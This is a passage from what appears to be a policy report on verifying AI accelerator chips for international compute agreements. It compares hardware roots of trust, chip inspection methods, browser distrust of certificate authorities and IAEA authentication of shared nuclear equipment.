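The two identities matter more for attestation. The factory identity comes from a secret seed, *s*, which the manufacturer sets. The field identity also depends on *e*, a 256-bit random number that the owner can add after delivery:

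*factory key = F(s)*

*field key = F(s, e)*

Here *F* stands for the one-way steps that turn secrets into keys. If Calder kept a copy of *s*, it could compute the factory key of every GPU it had sold, but not a field key without *e*.

This would have helped the inspectors at rack 14. With Caliptra, they could put a fresh random number into the fuses, erase their own copy and certify the field key. They would have to certify it themselves rather than rely on Caliptra, which certifies the field key with the factory key. If Calder had kept *s*, it could use the factory key to certify an invented field key. The new identity wouldn't help against an operator who could read the fuses with laboratory equipment, because that operator would get both secrets.

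| Power | Who has it in OpenTitan | Who has it in Caliptra | What a regulator or treaty body could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the factory identity | Maker | Maker | Nothing, unless it supervises the factory |
| Sign the first replaceable firmware | Maker | Maker, plus the owner if it has registered a key | A veto, in Caliptra |
| Sign the firmware that runs afterward | Owner | Maker, plus the owner if it has registered a key | Full control in OpenTitan, a veto in Caliptra |
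| Certify the identity created after delivery | Maker's factory key, and the owner | Maker's factory key, and the owner | Its own certificate |
| Release the chip to a new owner | Owner | Owner, in recent versions | The unlock key, or its equivalent |

Ownership transfer, in the last row, is newer in Caliptra than in OpenTitan. ABI Research, a market-research firm, lists it among the additions in a recent Caliptra release.

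Caliptra also depends on the closed chip around it. According to CHIPS Alliance, that chip must measure the code and settings it starts with and pass the measurements to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. If Calder's circuits sent Caliptra the digest of an approved release while the chip ran a different one, Caliptra would sign a false report with a valid key.

### From a published design to one piece of silicon

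A regulator can't tell what is in a particular chip by reading OpenTitan's circuit code. The code describes the chip's logic, which a company converts into a physical layout using a factory's confidential library of components. The factory then prints the layout in dozens of layers. Somebody could add or change circuits at either stage.

Memory, fuses, clocks and sources of randomness were never open. They depend on the factory's process, and chipmakers usually license them under secrecy agreements. A weak source of randomness is especially dangerous because it could make a chip's secrets guessable even if every published circuit worked as designed.

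Two chips with identical layouts can also behave differently because of their fuses. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a version of OpenTitan built into larger chips, where fuses can hold patches to the permanent startup code. The maker can therefore fix a mistake without making new chips, but a regulator has to check each chip's fuse settings as well as the design.

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* specifies that a chip's first identity and its certificate are created only during manufacturing. A dishonest factory could therefore certify OpenTitan chips that don't exist, just as Calder could with GPUs.

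Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes a German security laboratory's tests of how well production chips resist attack. The laboratory opened the chips with acid and precision milling, tried to extract keys by measuring side effects of the chips' operation, such as power use, and tried to cause errors with lasers. Others can repeat the tests because the project publishes them. The work led to several hardening measures for future versions, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, but circuit improvements of this kind can't be applied to chips already in use. The laboratory did not report comparing the chip's layout with the published design.

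### Comparing chips with their designs

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an inspector can photograph a chip's circuits through its back without damaging it. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang demonstrated this with a modified digital camera and light at a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometers. The smallest detail that a microscope can separate is roughly:

*d = λ / (2 × NA)*

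where *λ* is the wavelength and *NA*, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With an aperture of 0.7, *d* is 750 nanometers. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, so a square of that size contains about 55 of them. Infrared images could show that a GPU has an extra block of memory or a missing processor, but not that someone has rewired ten transistors. Huang proposed combining the images with self-tests. The images would rule out large hidden circuits that could fake the test results, and the tests would check the small details.

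An electron microscope can show far smaller features, but the laboratory has to destroy the chip by removing one layer at a time. In 2023 Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues compared images of four chips with their layout files, in which they had planted 40 small differences. Their software found 37 and missed three, all on the most advanced chip, which was made with 28-nanometer technology. Current GPUs use technology several generations newer.

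Chip size is another obstacle to imaging. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second, with each pixel covering a square 5 nanometers wide, would take 38 days to image one layer of an H100, and the chip has many layers. It would image one layer of a 5-square-millimeter security chip in less than six hours. If the regulator destroyed a random sample of 300 GPUs, the GPUs alone would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, while 300 small security chips would cost very little. This favors keeping the root of trust on a separate chip. OpenTitan allows this, but Caliptra, by design, does not.

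Some changes to a chip leave its layout untouched. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites researchers who altered a chip by changing its doping, the trace elements that control how silicon conducts. Cankaya considers such changes nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, which may be too pessimistic. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that a microscope can reveal them if the laboratory polishes the chip down to the right layer. The laboratory would still have to look for them specifically.

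All of these methods also need a trustworthy layout to compare with. OpenTitan publishes its circuit code, but the layout contains the factory's confidential components, so the regulator would need the maker's files and a way to trace them back to the code. Destroying a chip to inspect it also shows only what was in that chip. The chips still in the data center came from the same factory, but they may have been made on a different day or for a different customer.

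### A guard processor beside the accelerator

Some researchers propose having a small chip oversee the GPU, because a small chip is easier to check. In Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal by Petrie and colleagues, a separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator and monitors every instruction and data transfer. According to Ansari, the processor could count operations, record which data a training run used and prove that certain operations did not take place. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra so that outsiders can audit it.

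This could answer the compliance question. It would also let the treaty parties choose a guarantee processor from a supplier other than the accelerator's maker. They would still depend on that maker for the connections, because if a hidden data path bypassed the guarantee processor, the processor would count only part of the work. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the constant monitoring would slow the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early versions may be less secure.

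Petrie has also proposed thousands of small security blocks spread across the accelerator, each of which stops working without a fresh license. With 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block protected against power measurement and induced faults. A more basic drawback for a regulator that distrusts the manufacturer is that the blocks are part of the manufacturer's own chip.

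Neither idea is close to use. Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how ready they are:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection, coarse power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term | Chip registries, location from network delay, attestation with today's commercial technology |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters, guarantee processors, off-switches, attestation that resists a state |
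| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Ansari considers six mechanisms central to a treaty: operation counters, proofs of how a model was trained, guarantee processors, off-switches, inspections, and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four still need research. The ratings are Ansari's own judgment based on published work, so secret programs may be further along.

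These mechanisms may also arrive too late. Ansari expects the leverage for requiring them in new chips to weaken as more countries learn to make advanced chips, perhaps by 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Ansari cites estimates for development and deployment that total five and a half to eight years. If work had begun when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034, and much of that range is too late in the pessimistic case.

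How secure the hardware has to be depends on the opponent. Ansari distinguishes companies, which mostly attack software, from well-funded groups that can physically attack a few chips and from states with full semiconductor laboratories. Even a state can't edit thousands of chips one at a time, so Ansari argues that a treaty needs hardware that shows evidence of tampering, not hardware that is tamper-proof. This standard works against an operator who attacks chips after delivery. It does much less against what Ansari calls the more serious threat from states, a back door added to a whole production run during design or manufacturing, because those chips are altered before they are sealed and their seals stay intact.

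### Leaving the accelerator out of the chain of trust

Cankaya draws a more radical conclusion, and advises researchers to put much less effort into accelerators or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own simple devices, and those devices check the accelerators' work from outside:

1. Optical splitters copy the network traffic that enters and leaves a group of accelerators and send the copy to a tap, a device that computes digests of it.
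2. The tap sends only the digests to the other state. The operator keeps the data and recomputes the digests, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. Later, the other state picks digests at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed room in its own data center.
4. At least three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the work and compare their results.
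5. A short verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

An operator that had run something else would fail to reproduce the recorded traffic, whatever its GPUs had signed. The check does not use NVIDIA's certificates or reference values. The room could even use NVIDIA's GPUs to repeat the work. A small trusted device would give the GPU the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer, so a dishonest GPU could not simply return it.

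Both sides have to examine only simple parts, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibers, which is much easier than examining a processor. The system could also work with accelerators already in service. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. Inspecting every server in such a fleet once would cost about $2 million, but would not show what the GPUs do between visits.

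If 3,000 random checks all succeed, the other state can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. If every record covered the same amount of work, 0.1% of them would cover the work of 100 of the fleet's 100,000 GPUs. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 100 GPUs could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, well below the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act.

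The design replaces trust in chips with several demanding assumptions. Guards, cameras and sensors must watch the data center constantly, because a hidden radio link or an extra cable would bypass the taps. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit such leaks to less than a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. Almost all outgoing traffic must be reproducible, which means recording details such as how many requests the GPUs processed together. The two sides also need a procedure for determining whether a mismatched result comes from cheating or a faulty memory chip.

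Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model. A few hundred accelerators can answer users' requests while exchanging little data with the outside, so a tap at the boundary is enough. A large training run spreads over a whole cluster, so the taps must either surround all of it or copy traffic from the much faster links inside. Engineers have not yet shown that passive splitters work at those speeds under realistic conditions, and nobody has built the complete system.

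Even with "no mutually trusted chips", a state can still trust chips of its own. Cankaya treats any processor as untrusted unless the state relying on it made and assembled it at home. The US and China might meet that condition for simple devices. Malaysia's regulator would probably have to use another country's hardware, so it would again be relying on a foreign manufacturer, though for a much simpler device than a GPU.

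Finally, the taps can monitor only data centers that both sides know about. A government that had secretly moved 20,000 GPUs to an undeclared site could let inspectors watch all its declared sites and pass every check. The proposal leaves this problem out of scope, so the parties would still need a reliable count of the chips from factory records, customs data and inspections.

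## How browsers withdraw trust from certificate authorities

Designs that bypass the manufacturer's certificate aren't ready, so regulators need a way to stop trusting a manufacturer that proves unreliable. Browser makers already have a way to do this with the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. Since 2011 they have dropped several authorities, at first overnight and later with cut-off dates that spared most of the honest websites.

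### Rules, audits and public logs

Each major browser maker runs a root program, which decides whose root certificates its browser accepts. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), an authority keeps its place only while its value to users exceeds the risk of including it, and Google makes that judgment at its "sole discretion". The policy also sets conditions:

- An outside auditor must examine the authority at least once a year, without gaps, starting when it creates its root key.
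- The authority must report every incident publicly, however minor it seems.
- Since June 15, 2026, the authority must submit each certificate to a public log before issuing it.
- A root key can be at most five years old when the authority applies, and Chrome drops it after 15 years.
- A company that buys an authority can't assume that Chrome will trust the new owner.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has similar rules and lets anyone open a public case against an authority (Mozilla, *CA/Incident Dashboard*). It counted roughly 160 incidents in a year, many involving authorities that revoked faulty certificates too late (Mozilla, 2025).

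The public logs are part of a system called Certificate Transparency. An authority sends a draft of each certificate to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority includes in the final certificate. Chrome rejects website certificates that lack these timestamps. The log's mathematical structure lets outsiders check that its operator hasn't deleted or altered an entry.

A bank that watches the logs can therefore spot a certificate for its own website that it never requested. The logs don't prevent false certificates, and *F-PKI* (2021) points out that detection depends on outside monitors that keep complete copies of the logs and search them correctly. Even so, *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) describes the logs as a success and formal audits as "rather blunt tools" for catching false certificates.

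### From emergency removal to cut-off dates

The dates below are Mozilla's for DigiNotar and Chrome's for the rest.

| Authority | First announcement | Cut-off for new certificates | Certificates already issued | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (Netherlands) | Late August 2011 | Immediate | Rejected within days | At least 531 false certificates |
| Symantec (US) | March 2017 | December 1, 2017 | Rejected in April and October 2018 | About 35,000 of the top million sites still affected in July 2018 |
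| Entrust (US) | June 27, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | Accepted until they expire | No count from Google |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | May 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | Accepted until they expire | No count from Google |
| Firmaprofesional (Spain) | July 10, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | Accepted until they expire | 948 certificates in use at the end of August |

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar for the Dutch government. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10, 2011. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew of, but missed one for Google's websites. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The investigators could not tell how many more false certificates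 existed, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with their logs.

DigiNotar hadn't warned Mozilla about the false certificates, although some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. According to Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), this was one reason for removing the company completely. Mozilla at first spared DigiNotar's certificates for Dutch government sites because the government said the intruder had not reached them. Within days the government withdrew that assurance, and Mozilla rejected those certificates too. Mozilla also added an explicit block because, even with the root deleted, a second authority could have vouched for DigiNotar's key (Mozilla, 2011). DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

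A cut-off date would not have been safe in this case. The authority itself writes the issue date into each certificate, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder could have copied the dates and serial numbers of genuine certificates. Authorities can also lie about dates, as WoSign, a Chinese authority, did when it backdated certificates to get around a deadline, which Mozilla found in 2016. A timestamp from an independent log solves this problem because the authority can't backdate it alone.

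In 2017 Google found that Symantec had let at least four outside organizations issue certificates without proper supervision. Google put the number of improperly issued certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec said it was only 127. Symantec had accounted for more than 30% of valid website certificates in January 2015, and Google feared that removing it immediately would produce so many warnings that users would learn to ignore them.

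Google first proposed shortening the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates in steps, from 33 months to nine. Website owners complained that they couldn't work out when their sites would break. The final plan, described in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017), used fixed dates instead. Several browser makers agreed on it, according to *Mozilla’s Plan for Symantec Roots* (Markham, 2017). Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, which replaced the certificates for free.

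In July 2018, 3.5% of the top million sites still had certificates that browsers would soon reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. Mozilla then postponed its final step by one Firefox release because the figure was still well over 1%, as Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* explains.

Entrust lost browser trust without any known attack on users. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unkept promises. DigiCert (2024), a competitor, adds that Entrust had admitted to issuing more than 26,000 faulty certificates and had taken no steps to revoke them, although the rules require revocation within five days. In a case on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Bugzilla, a commenter counted 310 of 1,176 faulty certificates revoked after 43 days.

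This time Chrome used the log timestamps, rejecting Entrust certificates logged after November 11, 2024, and accepting earlier ones until they expired. Entrust arranged for another authority, SSL.com, to serve its customers, according to Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers*. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, told Entrust on Chrome's behalf that the company might regain trust by showing real change. Final removal came later. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* lists two Entrust roots that Mozilla planned to stop accepting for websites.

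Software can keep accepting a distrusted authority's old certificates only if it can apply a cutoff date. Ayer (2024) warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that many Linux and open-source programs also use Mozilla's list of roots. A program that reads only the list must either keep trusting a root completely or reject every certificate issued under it.

Google used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock but gave only two months' notice. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) again cites a pattern of failures rather than a single breach. It lists the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, among the issuer names website owners should look for, so a government connection did not protect an authority.

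The removals of 2026 were more routine. On July 1 Chrome began phasing out three DigiCert roots because it now requires roots that serve only websites, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*. Firmaprofesional broke the same rule. In its public incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company acknowledges that it twice told Google it would comply and left three other messages unanswered. It moved its website customers to DigiCert by the end of August and planned to request removal of its old root from October 19.

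A commenter on that report objected that Firmaprofesional was leaving the fault in place until Chrome's deadline, "allowing the violation to time out". This is a drawback of gentle cut-offs, because an authority that has decided to leave has little reason to repair existing faults.

### A procedure for chip endorsers

Regulators could adapt these steps for companies that certify chips. Before accepting Calder's root certificate, a regulator could require that Calder:

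1. uses the root only for device identities, with a separate intermediate certificate for each factory and quarter;
2. undergoes yearly audits by an auditor the regulator chooses, starting when Calder creates the root key;
3. has a tested plan for replacing many certificates at once, which Mozilla (2025) required authorities to document by December 1, 2025;
4. builds chips to which an owner or inspector can add a second identity after delivery.

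Calder would then submit every device certificate to at least two public logs before the chip left the factory. Organizations in different countries should run the logs, and the regulator's verifier would reject any certificate without timestamps from at least two logs. To protect trade secrets, the logs could publish only a digest of each certificate, although the number of entries would still reveal how many chips Calder makes.

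One of the web's main safeguards is that a site's owner, such as a bank, can recognize a false certificate for its own site. A chip log lacks this safeguard because an invented GPU has no owner who would complain. The auditor would instead have to compare the number of log entries with the number of chips the factory packaged, sold and scrapped.

Calder would also have to report a stolen key, a false certificate or a late revocation to the regulator within 72 hours and the public within 30 days. The regulator could extend the public deadline if publishing the report would help attackers exploit an unfixed flaw. Researchers, operators and competitors should also be able to open a case, because a company may hide its own breach, as DigiNotar did from Mozilla for six weeks.

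If Calder kept failing, the regulator would set a cut-off date. Its verifier would reject chips whose certificates had log timestamps after that date, but would still accept installed chips. When Google announced a cut-off for Entrust, it told Entrust's customers that they could postpone the effect by getting a new certificate before the deadline. With similar notice, Calder might certify a year's worth of keys in advance and put them into chips later. The regulator could prevent this by making the cut-off take effect the day it is announced, or by capping the number of certificates at Calder's normal monthly output.

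The regulator needs to set a separate date for removing Calder's root. On the web, a root becomes unnecessary once the last certificate under it expires, which took little more than a year in Entrust's case. But device certificates may last as long as the chip or have no practical expiry date. The regulator could, for example, remove the root five years after the cut-off and have inspectors certify the remaining chips before then. It should also block Calder's key explicitly, as Mozilla did with DigiNotar's, in case a server maker has vouched for it.

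### A breach after a million chips

Suppose Calder has shipped a million GPUs over 20 months when it discovers a breach. Which steps still work depends on what went wrong:

| Step | A thief copied a factory signing key | A thief copied the keys inside the chips | Calder knowingly certified invented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log | Exposes the thief's certificates | No help, because the certificates are genuine | Shows a surplus, if someone counts the chips |
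| Incident report | Works once Calder notices | Works once Calder notices | Calder, or a government that compelled it, would stay silent |
| Cut-off | Stops new false identities | Keeps out new chips until Calder secures its factory | Stops new false identities |
| Final removal | Possible after Calder issues new certificates | Possible only if the chips can take new identities | Possible after inspectors certify the real chips |

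The logs help most when a signing key is stolen. Suppose a thief copied Calder's key at the end of month 14, when Calder had certified 700,000 GPUs. The thief can write any date into a false certificate but can't get a log timestamp from before the theft. The regulator can therefore keep accepting the certificates of all 700,000 GPUs.

To pass the verifier, the thief must also submit the false certificates to the logs. If the logs contain 300,400 entries from the last six months and Calder made 300,000 GPUs in that time, 400 entries are false. Calder can identify them from its factory records if it kept those records off the computers the thief broke into. Without the logs, the regulator would have a million certificates and, like DigiNotar's investigators, no sure way to tell which were false.

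Leaked device keys would be much worse. An impostor would present a genuine certificate with a genuine timestamp, so neither the log nor the cut-off would expose it. If the chips could take new identities, inspectors could visit them all. At the earlier estimate of $20 per GPU, that would cost about $20 million and occupy 50 pairs of inspectors for a year, spread across every country that had bought the chips. Otherwise, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. A regulator would be unlikely to order that and would have to rely on visits instead.

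The fourth admission condition therefore matters most for chips already in use. Calder can meet it only when it designs the chip, so a regulator that first asks for it after a breach will be years too late.

### What the web had that chips lack

Website owners could replace a failing authority's certificate within hours by getting a new one from another authority. Even so, thousands of prominent sites ignored more than a year of warnings about Symantec. An operator whose chips have permanent identities might be unable to comply at all, so regulators should expect far more requests for delay.

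The web also had many outside observers, who could find problems because anyone can collect and examine website certificates. Google wrote that Symantec's failures were "trivially identifiable" from information that was public or that Symantec had shared. Audits performed poorly on the web. An auditor had attested that DigiNotar effectively controlled its keys, but after the break-in Fox-IT found weak passwords, unpatched software and servers without antivirus protection, according to SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*. A chip regulator would still have to depend more on audits, because few people can see inside a chip factory.

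Mozilla changed its rules in July 2026 to make certificate authorities' systems easier to understand and audit (Mozilla, *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI*, 2026). A chip regulator could similarly help outsiders audit Calder by requiring it to publish how its factories create, certify and store keys.

Browser makers can also act without anyone's permission. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla set cut-off dates for Entrust that fell within 19 days of one another, according to DigiCert and Cloudflare. When a reader accused Mozilla of acting as judge, jury and executioner over DigiNotar, Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users could choose another browser.

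A regulator can't give that answer, because operators have no other regulator to choose. Calder could challenge the decision in court or ask its home government to retaliate with tariffs or export restrictions. A government might also stop trusting a foreign chipmaker to protect a domestic one and call it a security measure. To make such protectionism harder, the regulator could publish its criteria in advance, give Calder a short deadline to respond and base its decision on evidence that other countries' regulators can check.

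Browser makers aren't neutral either. The Symantec plan exempted a few independently run authorities under Symantec's roots, including Google's own. The exemption had a technical justification, since companies other than Symantec controlled those authorities' keys, but it also spared Google a problem that the plan caused for Symantec's other customers.

### Distrusting a dominant chipmaker

Browser makers dropped DigiNotar in days but took 19 months to drop Symantec. In a 2016 paper on web certificates, Adrian Perrig and colleagues called this the "too-big-to-be-revoked" problem. Browsers could remove an authority as large as Symantec only because DigiCert could take over its customers. No other company could take over Calder's chips so easily, and an operator whose software works only on Calder's GPUs may have no good alternative when buying new ones.

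A single country's threat to cut off Calder's sales would be weak. Suppose Calder sells 50,000 GPUs a month at $30,000 each, and one country buys 2,000 of them. A cut-off would put $60 million of Calder's $1.5 billion in monthly sales at risk, and if chips were scarce, Calder could sell those GPUs elsewhere. The country, meanwhile, would get no new GPUs from its main supplier. Ten such countries acting together would put 40% of Calder's sales at risk, but Calder's home government could press each of them to drop out.

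Calder would know this, so a threat of complete removal would probably not change its behavior. Smaller penalties are more believable because a regulator can tolerate the consequences of carrying them out. The regulator could stop using Calder's verifier, reject new chips from one factory, or require an inspector's certificate for each new GPU.

Before Symantec decided to sell its certificate business, browser makers planned to let it keep its customers while an independent company issued the certificates. Regulators could similarly require an independent company to hold the signing keys in Calder's factories. Calder could keep selling chips, and no operator would lose a working GPU. The independent company's staff would have to confirm that each key came from a physical chip, and they could still miss a secret copy that Calder made earlier in production.

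Regulators could credibly threaten to remove Calder completely only once most installed chips had a second endorser, such as an inspector or the chips' owner, and operators could buy new chips from another manufacturer. Regulators would have to arrange both while they still trusted Calder.

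## How nuclear inspectors authenticate equipment they do not own

A regulator that needs Calder's chips has to rely on evidence from devices that Calder designed and an operator controls. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them, and some of the instruments it reads belong to the plants it inspects. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the agency's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from spent reactor fuel. At West Valley, New York, in 1969, the inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings.

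### When the IAEA shares equipment

The IAEA now has its own instruments but still shares many. Its standard agreement with states requires it to make full use of each state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Modern plants also need expensive detectors deep inside automated process areas, where there may be no room for a second set. The IAEA can share instruments with the plant's operator, a national authority or a regional one such as Euratom, the European nuclear authority. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union*, Euratom inspectors carried out some inspections under IAEA observation and others in joint teams.

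The IAEA (2022) defines authentication measures as those that assure the agency that information "actually comes from the particular equipment and is genuine". American arms-control specialists use "authentication" more broadly, to mean gaining confidence that a reported result reflects the true state of the item.

A reading can have a valid signature and still be wrong. During commissioning of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, air collected under sheaths around the tubes that measured the contents of an important tank, which made the pressure readings incorrect. Signing the readings would not have revealed the error, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense.

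Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, set out the IAEA's conditions for sharing:

- The agency's head of safeguards must approve each arrangement.
- Specialists must look for weaknesses in the equipment as the partners will actually use it, in addition to the usual security review.
- The equipment stays under seal, and the partner can't open it unless the IAEA is present.
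- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- The partner may have to wait for the data, and may never see some of it.

If equipment doesn't meet the conditions, the parties must agree on other measures to compensate. The IAEA can also use an operator's untrusted data as a consistency check. But it won't base independent conclusions on an instrument's readings if someone has compromised a component critical to the instrument's security.

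The IAEA must treat a partner as a potential adversary unless its director general orders otherwise. Partners often ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk, of the US laboratory Sandia, and Zendel, of the IAEA, reply that the trust partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. They add that, without adequate protection, the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tampered with IAEA equipment is that they don't know.

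### Keeping the operator away from the data

The IAEA designs its protections to withstand a state adversary. It assumes that the adversary knows everything about a system except the passwords and secret keys, has a copy to practice on, and can counterfeit any enclosure it damages. The adversary can also reach every cable outside the sealed boxes.

Data therefore needs to be signed before it enters such a cable. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel et al., 2019) describes a Sandia device that connects to an operator's instrument as close to the sensor as possible. It makes an exact copy of the data, signs and encrypts it, and sends it to the inspectors without disrupting the operator's own system. Sandia tested the device at Springfields, a British nuclear site. However, if someone had put shielding in front of the sensor, the device would still sign the wrong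 reading.

Seals and tamper-indicating enclosures are meant to leave evidence of tampering with the sensor itself, not to keep intruders out. The IAEA's electronic seals monitor a loop, such as a fiber-optic cable, and record every opening. Inspectors also have to examine the enclosure and the way the seal is attached, because someone could cut through the back and leave the seal on the door intact. A worker may also break a seal by accident, so when inspectors find a broken one, they measure the material again to determine whether any is missing.

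Inspectors can test an instrument with a sealed radioactive source of known strength. If the reading is off, something has changed in the detector or its electronics. Inspectors also visit and take samples at short notice. Watching the operator handle samples can matter as much as the analysis. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before they were analyzed, so the analysis missed undissolved fuel particles.

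Comparing many sources makes falsification harder even when none of the data is signed. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings by hand from the chart recorders of 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson note that the operator would have needed great effort to falsify all the readings consistently.

The IAEA also avoids showing operators its measurements before they have declared their own. Suppose a tank holds 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors' slightly inaccurate instrument reads 99. An operator who saw that reading first could declare 99 kilograms and leave the other kilogram undeclared.

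### Joint use at Rokkasho

Rokkasho was the IAEA's largest application of these methods. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms of plutonium, ten times the amount the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb. The agency recognized that measurements alone could not reliably detect a diversion of that size, so it added other checks on whether the plant was operating as declared.

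By 2009 the plant had more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. The IAEA shared many of them with the Japanese authorities and some with the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited. Most were originally designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly.

The inspectors checked the most important vessels most closely. Of the plant's hundreds of tanks and other vessels, they considered just under 100 relevant to safeguards. For the least important of these, they accepted the operator's calibration data and did their own calculations. They watched at least one calibration run for the more important vessels, and fully inspected three runs for the most important.

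For the metal tubes left over after the fuel dissolves, the plant has parallel measurements that use different physics. The operator's system stimulates the material and measures its response, while the inspectors' detectors count the neutrons that it emits naturally. Most of these neutrons come from curium rather than plutonium, so the inspectors have to convert:

*plutonium = curium × (plutonium-to-curium ratio)*

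A laboratory at the plant, shared by the IAEA and Japan, determines this ratio from samples. For crates of low-level waste, however, the operator supplies the ratio. If it were 10% too low, the plutonium estimate would also be 10% too low, even if the detectors worked and the signatures were valid. The operator's ratio is a little like a chipmaker's reference value, because in both cases the conclusion depends on a number from someone with an interest in the result.

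The shared laboratory also needs a substitute in case it cannot operate. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* describes how the inspectors' samples would be analyzed in the operator's laboratory, and identifies authenticating the samples and procedures as a challenge.

After this experience, Ehinger and Johnson strongly recommended that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever possible. They thought it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own the equipment from the start, though lack of space would always force some sharing.

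The IAEA nevertheless chose extensive joint use for J-MOX, a fuel factory on the same site. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. This time the agency set up a joint technical committee years before construction began, and the partners standardized components. But the IAEA still had to work out how to split and authenticate the signals from one of the operator's systems when the paper appeared around 2024.

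### Measuring plutonium behind an information barrier

In a civilian plant, inspectors can usually look at the raw data. Arms control is harder because the host fears that an instrument will reveal the design of its weapons, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the instrument. Under New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in 2026, inspectors could bring their own neutron detectors but could use them only for simple neutron counts. The host could spend up to eight hours examining the detectors and partly taking them apart, and it stored them between inspections.

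The US, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to learn more. Their Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, studied how the IAEA could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in classified form. The experts concluded that every suitable measurement method could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose an information barrier, which encloses the instruments and lets out only the answers to agreed questions, as red or green lights. They settled on three questions:

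1. Is plutonium present?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 at most 0.1, as in weapons-grade material?
3. Is the mass above an agreed minimum?

Because of the barrier, a box that always showed three green lights would look just as convincing to the inspectors as one that worked. The initiative led to AVNG, a system meant to give them more reason to believe the lights. Smith and MacArthur report in *AVNG* (2019) that all three parties took part in the initial design, the US paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear laboratory, built it.

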